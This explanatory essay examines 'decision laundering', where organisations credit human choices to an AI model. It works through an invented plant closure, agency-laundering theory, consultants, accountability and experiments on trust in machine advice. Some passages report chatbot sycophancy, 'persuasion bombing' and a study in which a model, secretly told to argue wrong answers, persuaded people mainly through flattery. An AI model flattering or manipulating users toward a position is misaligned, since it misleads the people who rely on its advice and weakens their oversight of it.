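# Decision laundering: when an organisation treats an AI recommendation as an impartial outside opinion

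## What decision laundering is and why an outside voice carries weight

Decision laundering is presenting a choice that people made, or ought to make, as the impartial finding of an AI model. The metaphor comes from money laundering, in which criminals pass illegal income through ordinary businesses to hide where it came from. In an organisation, a manager or department leans towards one course of action, someone puts the question to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the answer looks like the view of a disinterested outsider, which obscures where the judgement came from. The people involved may do this knowingly, or they may sincerely believe that the model has settled the matter.

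An organisation launders a decision when it gives a false account of where the choice came from, even if the choice itself was right. A director who asks a model for the arguments on both sides, picks one and signs a statement of reasons has not laundered the decision. Neither has a director who follows the model's advice and explains why it seemed sound.

Decision laundering occurs when an organisation picks among options and credits the choice to a model. Few writers use the phrase, and it is narrower than three better-established terms. In 2019 the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, gave the name "agency laundering" to hiding one's own responsibility by crediting a process with neutrality or reliability. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on government use of AI, uses "value laundering" for officials passing a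 contestable political choice through an opaque system, which makes it look technical. At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, complained of a decade of "accountability laundering", in which companies respond to failures by blaming the algorithm, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

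### Three forms

The plainest form of decision laundering is cover, in which a manager has already decided and wants a model's backing. The essayist JA Westenberg describes someone who frames the task to guarantee one output, or runs the query seven times until it gives the answer they wanted. Westenberg adds that cover can work even when the audience is not fooled, because the manager needs a public gesture that places the decision elsewhere, as Pontius Pilate did when he washed his hands. If that is right, growing scepticism about AI will not by itself end the practice.

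Decision laundering can also happen without anyone hiding anything, when a team asks a model an open question and takes the reply for independent judgement. According to *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions*, in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, managers who consult chatbots on difficult decisions typically believe that they are getting objective analytical support. Yahnite (2026), in *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*, describes the chief executive of a $2 million company who came to a meeting with a chatbot's choice of sales software, ZoomInfo. Yahnite thought a rival product, Apollo, suited the firm's budget and needs better. Yahnite sells this kind of advice, so the story is not neutral evidence that the chatbot was wrong, but it does show an executive treating a first answer as a finding. In IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'*,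 a lawyer at a legal technology start-up gave a more extreme account. She said her manager made structural decisions based solely on conversations with ChatGPT, and the company's direction changed from week to week, from medical malpractice to bankruptcy, as the conversations did.

Decision laundering is hardest to see when no one decides. Software ranks the suppliers or scores the loan applicants, the top entry becomes the default, and a person clicks "approve". In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader points out that a final signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) starts from the observation that a recommendation can both inform people and discourage them from acting otherwise, as when a judge hesitates to overrule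 a high risk score or a doctor fears the consequences of departing from the recommended treatment. One sign of this pressure, from a checklist in the Association for Business Psychology's *What Algorithmic Authority Is and Why it Matters for Business Psychologists*, is that exceptions need more justification than compliance does.

Using an AI recommendation as cover calls for a different remedy from drifting into following it by default. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the conditions under which AI accountability breaks down, makes a similar distinction between blame deflection, where people actively shift accountability onto the system or its users, and diffusion, where so many roles share responsibility that no single person is answerable. Catching a deflector requires evidence of what that person wanted beforehand, but with diffusion there may be no such evidence, because nobody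 wanted anything in particular.

### A plant closure, step by step

In an invented example, a packaging company has too much capacity, and its finance director tells an analyst that one of its two plants, A or B, must close. Somebody has already fixed the option set, the list of alternatives that reaches the people who decide. It leaves out running both plants on shorter shifts, selling one as a going concern, and waiting a year to see whether orders recover. Somebody removed those alternatives before anyone opened a chatbot, and no document records who.

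The analyst writes a prompt that names three criteria: unit cost, the age of the machinery and the distance to the largest customers. It leaves out redundancy pay and the fact that plant A is the biggest employer in its town. The analyst also attaches a spreadsheet that puts unit cost at €4.10 in plant A and €3.80 in plant B. The spreadsheet presents these figures as fact, but they include a share of head-office overhead. Under an old bookkeeping convention, the accountants allocate that overhead by headcount, which adds €0.45 a unit at A and only €0.10 at B. Head office will cost the same whichever plant closes, and without the overhead A is the cheaper plant, at €3.65 against €3.70.

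The model's first memo is hedged and ends with a request for more data, so the analyst adds an instruction to give a clear recommendation and runs the prompt again. The second memo favours closing A, mainly because of unit cost. Nobody at the company decided that unit cost should outweigh delivery distance; that weighting came from the model. The hedged version stays in the chat history, where no director will look for it.

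The recommendation then goes onto a slide with room for one line, "The AI recommends A". The slide leaves out the memo's condition that the company be able to renew the lease on plant B. It also leaves out the analyst, the prompt, the spreadsheet and the discarded first draft. The change of grammatical subject matters most. If the line had read "Finance proposes closing A because of unit cost", a director would have known whom to ask and what to ask about.

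The board talks for twenty minutes about severance terms and the press, then approves. Its vote is the authorisation, by which people with authority commit the organisation. The selection, the choice of one option over the others, happened earlier, somewhere between the overhead formula and the second run of the prompt, although the directors assume it happened inside the model.

The documents would be the same whether the finance director had wanted plant A shut since the spring or everyone involved had been entirely sincere. They would look much the same if planning software had flagged the lowest-ranked plant and nobody had objected, so they reveal little about intent. The trouble starts when someone asks for reasons. Shabad's *The three-year test* (2026) proposes asking whether a senior leader could reconstruct and defend a three-year-old decision without documents and under hostile questioning.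 The packaging company's directors could produce the memo and the minutes, but they could not explain why unit cost outweighed everything else, because none of them had weighed it against the other factors.

### How a language model produces a recommendation

The directors' assumption would be less tempting if they knew how the memo was produced. A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and adjusting it when the prediction is poor. It generates a reply fragment by fragment, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a different memo on a second run. Current models also reason at length in writing before they answer, and many can search for documents or run calculations. Their analysis is often good. But when a business question takes the form "A or B?",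 the model tends to pick one whether or not the attached evidence can support a choice.

After a chatbot learns to predict text, developers make it helpful through further training, based partly on human approval. People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the training shifts the model towards answers of that kind. One side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. In *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?*, the lawyer Loring (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found chatbots 49% more sycophantic than people. People who try to check the output may also face what Steven Randazzo, a researcher at Harvard, described to MIT Sloan as "persuasion bombing", in which a model responds to a challenge by trying hard to persuade the person that its position is right.

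The model's input is also limited to the prompt, the attached files and whatever its tools can fetch. Small differences in that input can reverse the advice. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh's guidelines for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, works through a ministry's question about city traffic. Asked for the best approach, the chatbot in their example recommends charging drivers at busy times. Asked for an approach that limits costs for low-income commuters, it recommends more public transport. Both answers are defensible, but the two questions imply different meanings of "best". Helming and Marsh invented the dialogue, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it explains their rule that officials should treat every output as a draft that "reflects choices you didn't make". In the plant case, the accountants made some of those choices and the analyst made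 some. Others came from the model's training, and nobody at the company could give a reason for them.

Helming and Marsh also warn about convergence. If the finance director, the head of operations and a sceptical board member all put the plant question to the same model, with the same spreadsheet, they may get three similar memos. Those memos are closer to one opinion than to three, even though they look independent.

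Finally, the model bears no consequences, since it has no job to lose if plant B's lease falls through and no home in plant A's town.

### Consultants, committees and fairness opinions

Managers looked for outside backing long before chatbots, and the best-studied supplier is the management consultant. In a passage that the blog Overcoming Bias quotes in *Freakonomics On Consulting*, the Oxford business historian Christopher McKenna says consultants provide both advice that the client lacks and legitimacy. A client who already has a plan hires consultants to confirm it, and in a political fight inside a firm both sides may hire their own. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Consulting — Has the Solution Become Part of the Problem?*, written after the industry's worldwide revenue had grown from $3 billion in 1980 to $22 billion in 1990, lists among clients' common complaints that consultants become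 "a rubber stamp for management decisions". A columnist in The Independent argues that consultants form a barrier between boardroom and workforce, and let directors tell both shareholders and unions that the advice came from someone else.

Consultants do more than provide cover for decisions. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) uses Belgian value-added tax records from 2002 to 2023 to see which firms bought strategy advice and what happened to them afterwards. The buyers were mostly large firms with high labour productivity, and the most and least profitable firms were more likely to hire consultants than those in between. *Are consultants really an utter waste of time and money?* (Irish Times, 2025) highlights the finding that less productive clients gained more in productivity. Advice that only provided cover should not have this effect. But legitimacy may still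 explain some of the gains, since a consultant's report can give a manager the backing to push through a sound plan that colleagues had blocked.

Consultants have to earn the trust that makes their support useful to a decision maker. In *Consultants as legitimizers*, Bouwmeester and van Werven (2011) studied four public-sector decisions. For each, they compared a report by a consultant who supported the decision with one by a consultant who played devil's advocate, and they interviewed the reports' writers. They found that people often suspect the supporting consultant of being the decision maker's political ally, and they examined how such consultants put effort into their approach to counter the suspicion. A chatbot faces less of this suspicion. Loring argues that the opacity of AI systems creates an illusion of precision and objectivity, so consumers may trust a chatbot more than a human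 adviser.

Boards buy a more formal kind of backing when they sell a company. A fairness opinion is a letter in which an investment bank, or a similar adviser, states whether a merger price is financially fair to shareholders. These letters became routine after 1985, when Delaware's Supreme Court, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, held directors liable for approving a sale on too little information. The bank's fee often depends on the deal closing, which gives it a stake in the outcome, but everyone involved knows who signed the letter and who paid for it. Buying outside expertise of any kind affects how accountable a board remains, as Passador (2024) argues in *How Board Consultants Can Affect Corporate Governance and the Business Judgment Rule*, so directors cannot treat it as neutral.

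A model resembles these hired advisers in several ways. It is outside the organisation's hierarchy, it writes like an expert, and the client sets the question. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) lists the output of both IT systems and consultancies among the contributions that make responsibility ambiguous and that organisations must still trace to human beings.

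A model has nothing to lose. A consultancy that gives a client absurd advice on plant A risks its reputation with the next client. Its contract sets out what it will examine, and the client can sue if the work is negligent. The company that sells the chatbot also has a reputation and a contract, but they attach to the software as a product, and the company never agreed to examine two packaging plants. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) explains that accountability requires a forum, such as a court or a board, that can request information from an agent, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction. A director can question the model and get replies, but no one can sanction it. A 1979 IBM training manual, quoted in Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, warns that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that it must never make a management decision.

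AI also makes an outside opinion cheaper. McKenna's warring factions each had to pay for a consultancy, whereas each could now get a memo from a model in under a minute. Westenberg thinks a model also removes the risk of exposure, because a committee member can leak and a consultant can talk on a podcast, but the model will never reveal how many times somebody ran the query. The user's account can still expose the queries, though. At the legal start-up that IBTimes UK described, staff discovered that they could read the manager's ChatGPT conversations in shared accounts.

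## When using a model hides who decided, and why people must answer

When the packaging company's directors read "The AI recommends A", they learn nothing about the people who framed the question. Rubel and colleagues argue that hiding those people is wrong in itself, even if closing plant A was the right choice. Their argument starts from what it means to be responsible for something.

### Role, causation and capacity

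The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a captain who gets drunk and wrecks a ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the employer has to pay for the losses. Rubel and colleagues use the story to separate three kinds of responsibility. The captain has role responsibility, because the job includes foreseeing and avoiding dangers to the ship, and causal responsibility, because any explanation of the wreck would have to mention the drinking. Capacity responsibility requires that a person could act deliberately and had access to the relevant facts, so a captain who drank because of severe clinical anxiety might lack it. On this account, people are morally responsible for an outcome only when all three kinds apply.

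People who are morally responsible for something have a duty to explain their reasons and intentions when others ask, in terms those others understand. Rubel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Peter Strawson's idea that resentment and admiration belong to relationships between people. If an autopilot steers a ship home through a storm, the passengers may well feel relieved, but it would make no sense to admire the autopilot as they would a captain.

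At the packaging company, the finance director has role responsibility for the proposal to close a plant and causal responsibility for requesting the analysis. The director's capacity responsibility depends on whether they knew, or could have found out, that the accountants' way of allocating head-office overhead made plant A look expensive.

### The chair's committee and the five conditions

Rubel and colleagues base their definition on a story about a university. A department chair with authority over the curriculum wants to drop phlogiston studies, named after a substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. She could do it alone, but she wants to avoid the anger of the colleagues who teach it, so she hands the decision to a committee of people she knows agree with her. When the phlogiston scholars complain, she says that the committee decided.

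The chair has misled her colleagues about the process. Worse, the deception lets her avoid explaining why she wanted phlogiston dropped, which she should have to do even if dropping it was sensible. The phlogiston scholars have a right to ask for her reasons, but now they can only ask why she appointed a committee, and she has a respectable answer to that.

The definition that Rubel and colleagues draw from the story has five conditions, and a person launders their agency when all five hold. They fit the plant closure closely if the finance director had wanted plant A shut since the spring:

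1. *The person is morally responsible for the matter.* Proposing how to cut capacity is part of the finance director's job.
2. *The person ensures that something else, such as a committee or a machine, has a causal part in it.* The director has an analyst put the question to a model, and the weight that the model's memo gives to unit cost becomes part of the reason why A closes.
3. *The person credits that other thing with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, openly or by implication.* Nobody at the company has to call the model impartial. Putting "The AI recommends A" in front of a board implies it.
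4. *This obscures how far the person caused the outcome.* The directors cannot see that finance supplied the misleading cost figures, or that the analyst reran the prompt because the first memo was too cautious.
5. *The person therefore fails to give an adequate account.* Asked why A must close, the director produces the memo and keeps quiet about having wanted the closure for months.

The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. In a variant of the university story, the chair again wants to drop phlogiston studies and knows that any full committee would vote the same way, because the subject has few supporters. This time she refers the matter to a committee because she believes departments should govern themselves. Rubel and colleagues do not count this as laundering. She has to explain only her decision to appoint the committee, and she can do so honestly.

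A finance director could do something similar. Suppose the board had debated how much weight to give cost, delivery distance and local jobs, and had published a formula months earlier. A director who privately favoured A could run that formula and would have to explain only why they ran it, while the board answered for the weights. Asking a chatbot an open question is different. The phlogiston scholars can ask each committee member for reasons, but nobody at the packaging company chose the weighting in the model's memo. A manager who delegates to a model therefore has more to explain than one who delegates to colleagues, because nobody else can explain the decision.

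Rubel and colleagues also test the definition on real organisations. To keep drivers on the road, the ride-hailing company Uber reminded them when they were close to an earnings goal. Rubel and colleagues see no laundering there, because Uber's part in the nudge was plain. They do see it in Uber's forecasts of surge pricing, the higher fares charged when demand exceeds supply. A forecast drew drivers to an area, and their arrival could make the surge vanish. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said that "the market is setting the price".

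The Houston school district is closer to the plant example. From 2012 it set out to remove its least effective teachers, using software called EVAAS that estimated each teacher's contribution to pupils' test results. In the first three years it pushed out 20% to 25% of the teachers the software rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores, because the method was a trade secret. The district also refused to correct individual scores, saying that a new analysis would be expensive and might change everyone else's. It defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but that progress is a poor guide to how well one teacher teaches. The district had therefore given the dismissed teachers a faulty account of why they lost their jobs.

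In Wisconsin, by contrast, a judge sentencing Eric Loomis cited a high-risk score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the chance of reoffending, but also gave his own reasons. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the ruling left responsibility with the judges. They add that the judge would have laundered his agency if he had written only that he agreed with the COMPAS report, even if the sentence was sound.

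### An honest mistake about neutrality

Suppose the finance director had no preference between the plants and sincerely believed the model was neutral. The first three conditions still hold. The fourth and fifth don't mention intention, and the slide hides just as much from the board when the presenter is sincere. So an honest mistake can meet the definition. Rubel and colleagues accept that inadvertent laundering appears compatible with their account, but leave open how much it matters morally.

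Their discussion of Facebook suggests an answer. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's automated advertising system let buyers target people who had described themselves as "Jew haters", and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company had never intended or anticipated this use. Rubel and colleagues grant that Facebook may only have been negligent. They argue that this affects how much responsibility Facebook had, but that the company still laundered the responsibility it did have.

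People are responsible only for what they knew or could have found out under reasonable conditions. The finance director could have learned about the overhead convention with one call to the accountants. An outside board member who saw only the slide had less information, but could still have asked who wrote the prompt.

A director's sincerity matters most once someone asks for an explanation. A sincere director can repair the failure by handing over the spreadsheet, the prompt and both memos, and admitting that nobody examined the weighting. A director who wanted plant A shut all along cannot give a full account without confessing to that. Treating the two alike would be too harsh, but in both cases the workers at plant A don't know how the decision was made until the director explains it.

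### Responsibility gaps, laundered bias and laundered values

Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible for what some advanced machines do. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that a system that keeps learning after its release may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict or control, so it would be wrong to blame anyone for the resulting harm. He called this the "responsibility gap". One of his examples is a toy robot that learns its way around a new home and injures a child.

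Rubel and colleagues reply by looking at what people did before the accident. A manufacturer that sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler has something to explain, however unpredictable the robot was. They do not settle whether genuine responsibility gaps exist, but a manufacturer that claims one to avoid discussing its testing is laundering its agency. Similarly, even if nobody can say exactly why the model's memo put unit cost first, the company can still explain why it asked a model to choose between two plants without telling it how much each factor should count.

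"Bias laundering" is a narrower idea. The programmer Maciej Ceglowski told a conference in 2016 that machine learning "is like money laundering for bias". If police have patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily, their records will show more crime there, and a program that uses those records to assign patrols will repeat the pattern while appearing mathematically neutral. Rubel and colleagues treat this as one kind of agency laundering, since bias is only one of the things that people can hide behind a process. A related term, "masking", covers only the intentional use of data mining to conceal discrimination.

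Value laundering can happen even with perfect data. The question of how many jobs in one town are worth ten cents a unit has no technical answer, so a recommendation that appears to settle it conceals a choice about values. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, by the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, sorts government decisions by how exposed they are to this problem. In routine cases with fairly definite criteria, such as benefits claims, Caputo expects AI to make decisions easier to understand and contest. In technical rule-making, such as setting air-quality standards, it could help outsiders follow the evidence. The danger is greatest in choices such as how much economic disruption to accept in return for lower emissions. Caputo argues that in these cases AI should set out who gains and loses under each option, and elected institutions should choose.

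In 2020, after the pandemic led to the cancellation of school exams, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, partly according to each school's past results. This kept grades comparable between years but disadvantaged strong pupils at schools with weak records. Whether comparability mattered more than fairness to those pupils was a political question. *Equity Bias* (2026), a paper on the ethics of AI design, uses the case to illustrate what it calls the neutrality myth, in which political choices appear as technical necessities. Officials acknowledged the harm only after widespread protest.

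### Why a person has to answer

All these concepts assume that somebody should answer to a forum, such as a board, that can question and sanction them. This idea comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens's widely used definition of accountability. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) add in *Computer Says No* that a manager who delegates a task in most circumstances keeps the accountability that law or office attaches to it.

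Even leaving sanctions aside, a model cannot answer for the decision. If asked for its reasons, it will write some, and they may be good, but they are not the reasons the directors voted as they did. If shown the lease clause on plant B, it may revise its advice at once, but it cannot reopen the vote. It also lacks the reason to be careful that a director has when expecting to face a hall full of workers in plant A's town. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) similarly distinguishes producing an explanation on request from holding a position in which others can judge you and expect you to put things right.

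In the 1979 IBM training line that Bonderud quotes, a computer must never make management decisions because it can't be held accountable. That reasoning is incomplete, because a company could let the computer choose and appoint a person to answer for its choices. IBM's conclusion follows only if the person who answers for a decision must also have made it. The account in Rubel and colleagues supplies that premise. On their account, answering for a decision means giving one's own reasons for it, and someone who merely inherited the decision has none to give.

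Not everyone accepts IBM's premise. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) explores how to build accountability into software agents, programs that act on their own alongside many others. The norms it would encode include answering questions, keeping proper logs and choosing suitable sanctions and remedies. Better logs would help people find out what a program did. But a sanction such as withdrawing a program's permissions is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing a director, and it has little effect on the people who deployed the program. Hill leaves open whether artificial systems might one day be moral agents, and claims only that in organisations as they are now, people who give a task to a system still have the duties that come with their jobs.

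Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that people lose something when AI makes a life-changing decision about them, even if human experts would have decided the same way. The argument relies on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as moral agents. On this view, a defendant facing life in prison or a patient refused a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who understands what it will mean for that person's life and takes it on as their own. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight", which a judge does not do by reading out a program's verdict.

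Susienka distinguishes this from the responsibility gap, which is about whom to blame when things go wrong. The loss Susienka describes remains even when nothing goes wrong and everyone knows who the judge is. The people who hand over the decision also lose something, because they stop practising moral judgement and may come to doubt that they have anything to contribute.

Susienka's weakest claim is that probabilities give us no information about an individual case. A doctor who knows that a drug helps nine patients in ten has learned something useful about the next patient. But the point about respect does not depend on that claim. A harder problem is that plenty of human decisions fail the same test. An official who refuses forty applications in a morning bears no moral weight either, so the argument supports only those human decisions that are made attentively. Susienka also concedes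 that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer it. The essay leaves open, for public deliberation, which decisions need a human being.

Susienka writes about doctors, judges and citizens, and does not say whether employers owe their workers the same. The plant example shows why someone might think they do. If a manager can tell the workers at plant A only that the AI recommended closing their plant, they will conclude that nobody considered what the closure would do to them. As far as the company's documents show, they would be right, since the prompt left out the town.

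### A signature without control

The easiest way to satisfy these arguments is to leave the model's choice alone and add a human signature. The person who signs then becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in 2019, called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure that the automated system produced and that the operator had little power to prevent. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, in a Council of Europe report that Susienka quotes, calls such operators "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

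Adensamer and colleagues describe how people end up in that position. Employees who work with decision software usually have no say in whether their organisation adopts it. Their managers expect them to decide faster than before while also checking suggestions from a system they may only partly understand. Adensamer and colleagues think people can be held responsible for using a system only if they have the skill and knowledge to question it. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where nobody does.

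At the packaging company, the analyst is the obvious candidate for a crumple zone. An organisation can attribute the closure to the model when announcing it, then blame the analyst when the overhead error comes to light. Both responses protect the people who decided that either A or B had to close.

This is a strong objection to token sign-offs, but people who want human accountability can accept all of it. They need someone with the information, time and authority to say no. Adensamer and colleagues designed guidelines for employers and works councils, and a prototype digital tool called Vera, to map who is responsible for what before an organisation introduces decision software. Hill adds that where nobody can adequately understand the grounds for a decision, it may be better to make a smaller or more reversible commitment than to produce more paperwork.

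The case for making people answer for these decisions still rests more on principle than on evidence. The EU's AI Act and other laws call for human oversight, but *LAAF* (2026), a systematic review of research on accountability for language models, found that the literature does not define such oversight precisely enough. The review also found no shared way to measure accountability and few empirical evaluations of the proposed remedies.

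### Poor human judgement

A more radical objection is that human decision-makers do not deserve the protection. Rivalry and habit drive their meetings, and if a model chooses better, perhaps it should choose. Two scholars at Kozminski University in Warsaw debated many of these questions in a 2026 issue of the journal Collective and Individual Decisions.

Jemielniak (2026), in *The Optimization Trap*, argues that AI often makes organisations decide less rationally even when it improves their predictions. One reason is that software is built to optimise a measurable stand-in for what the organisation wants. For example, a widely used American healthcare program estimated patients' need for extra care from what their care had cost. Less had historically been spent on Black patients with the same level of illness, so the program underestimated their needs. Another reason is automation bias, the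 tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. Jemielniak also thinks that software leaves out the context of individual cases, and that its precise answers discourage people from asking whether they are pursuing the right goal.

Jemielniak points out that a candidate's score of 73 out of 100 looks like a reading from an instrument. An employee denied a promotion by a scoring system finds it hard to object, because there is no argument to rebut. "Measurements feel factual," Jemielniak writes. "Arguments invite counter-arguments." The form of the output helps to explain how an organisation can meet the third condition for agency laundering without anyone claiming that the machine is neutral.

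Przegalińska (2026), in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, replies that Jemielniak compares real software with an ideal of human judgement that organisations rarely attain. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how routines and institutional culture at NASA kept people from recognising danger before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Office politics and pressure to conform also distort decisions made without software. Przegalińska reads the healthcare case as a reason to choose better stand-in measures and audit for bias, rather than as evidence against software in general. Formal systems can make decisions easier to challenge, because outsiders can examine a rule but not a manager's hunch.

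Neither essay reports new data, and Przegalińska describes the existing evidence as mixed on whether people question their own assumptions better with algorithms than alone. The point about auditing is still a good one, because the packaging company's chat history contains the cautious first memo, and a conversation in a corridor would have left no record. Houston shows its limits, since the teachers there faced a system that nobody could audit in practice, even though an audit was possible in principle.

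The argument for accountability allows people to follow a better model, though Przegalińska does not go on to say that the better model should decide. A director who says "we used this demand forecast because it has beaten our planners for three years" has given a reason that others can check. Hill observes that a process can produce a correct recommendation even when nobody clearly answers for it, and that a well-documented approval can still rest on poor evidence.

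Making a person review every case may produce worse decisions where a model is plainly stronger and results are quick to measure. Hill cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues which found that, across experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. In such cases, an organisation can move the human decision earlier by having executives approve the goals, the thresholds and the limits on what the system may do, and answer for those choices.

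Closing a plant is different, because nobody can score the model's choice until somebody has decided how much the jobs in plant A's town should count. Handing the question to a model would not remove the politics either, because the same finance director would still supply the spreadsheet.

### Old advisers and lost caveats

Managers relied on other people's analysis long before AI, and decisions can be laundered without a computer. There is none in the story of the chair and her committee, and Rubel and colleagues insist that any process can serve for laundering. Caputo acknowledges in a footnote that the scholar Sheila Jasanoff had already described scientific advice to governments in similar terms. A consultant, unlike a model, can at least come to the meeting and defend the report. Even so, these precedents are a reason to put the same questions to consultants and expert panels, rather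 than a reason to exempt AI.

Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Huddersfield, accepts that the problem is old and offers a theory of how it works, in which caveats get lost as an analysis is summarised. For example, analysts might conclude with moderate confidence that Option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. Several summaries later, the executives who must approve the option read that "analysis identifies Option A as optimal", even though each summary may have been reasonable.

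Hill calls this process "qualification attrition", in which assumptions, uncertainty, dissent and other conditions weaken or disappear as a recommendation passes from stage to stage. It is different from shortening, since a one-page brief can keep every important condition that a two-hundred-page report buries. The result is a "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between the grounds a sound commitment needs and those the person approving it can obtain, understand and challenge. AI may widen the gap by producing more summaries, producing them faster and making each one look complete.

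At least three qualifications never reached the packaging company's board: the condition about plant B's lease, the overhead in the unit costs and the doubts in the first memo. This could have happened with competent, honest staff and without any laundering. If the slide had named finance instead of the AI, the directors would still not have known to ask about the lease. Keeping a named person accountable is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of failure.

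Hill turns the theory into four propositions. Losing more caveats widens the gap, even when each contributor is competent. A wider gap makes an organisation more likely to act on inadequate grounds, even when the analysis was good and people relied on it sensibly at each step. A challenge from someone with independent information preserves caveats better than more outputs based on the same premises. Giving the person who approves a decision better access to its grounds, along with the power to intervene, improves accountability more than adding another signature does.

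Hill presents the article as conceptual work. It measures no effect, and its literature search was targeted rather than exhaustive. Hill says the theory is only a useful synthesis of other people's ideas if lost caveats predict bad decisions no better than ordinary measures of decision quality do. To test this, researchers could compare successive versions of the same recommendation, record which conditions survive, and then ask the people who approved it to name the conditions. They would need to do the same for recommendations that people drafted without AI. Until someone does, the theory can't be used to estimate how often caveats are lost, or whether a model loses more of them than a chain of human summaries would.

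## Experiments on whether people defer to machine advice and fluent explanations

A manager who unintentionally launders a decision has trusted a model's answer more than it deserves. Psychologists began measuring how much people trust machines long before chatbots existed, and their early results conflicted.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In many of these experiments, a participant answers a question, receives advice and may then revise the answer. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the "weight of advice", which is the change in the participant's answer divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears a suggestion of 140 and settles on 120 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers can give everyone the same advice and change only the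 label that says who or what produced it.

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion".

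Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people relied more on the same advice when it was credited to an algorithm than when it was credited to other people. Their participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph or predicted a song's place in the charts. The effect, called "algorithm appreciation", weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

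The two findings are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. Logg's participants had no evidence that the algorithm made mistakes, whereas many of Dietvorst's had just watched it make some. People may trust machines fairly highly at first, then much less after seeing one make a mistake. If so, the packaging company is unlikely to learn caution from closing a plant, because it will never see how it would have done if it had closed plant B instead.

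Distrust of machine advice can also cause harm. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The paper also divides automation bias into errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they act on its wrong advice. Most of the experiments with language models test for errors of commission, but the packaging company's board also made an error of omission when nobody asked about the lease on plant B.

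### Advice from language models

Language models complicate these experiments because they can argue. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people discussed questions with a model and then reconsidered their answers. The 30 questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and each had two possible answers. They were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right. Each participant answered all 30, then discussed five of them with the model for up to five minutes each. Hidden instructions told the model which answer to argue for. In the early conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The final conversation tested how much that record mattered.

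When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that a model's record did not affect how persuasive it was. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted best.

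In the fourth experiment, people followed a model's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The model also wrote its own arguments, so the gap may not be due to algorithm appreciation alone. In the third experiment, a bare hint that the assistant considered a given answer correct was much less persuasive than a conversation. An analyst who spends an afternoon questioning a chatbot may therefore be more exposed to its influence than a director who reads one line on a slide. However, the line on the slide also implies a colleague's endorsement, which none of these experiments reproduced.

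The human advisers in Jones's experiment were fellow participants, and real experts may have more influence. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own experiments on complex judgements that human expertise still influences people more than algorithmic expertise does, the reverse of Jones's ranking. He adds that systems that give direct answers, instead of supporting people's own deliberation, increase reliance over time, and that people who have come to rely on them later miss even obvious errors. His article gives no figures for either finding.

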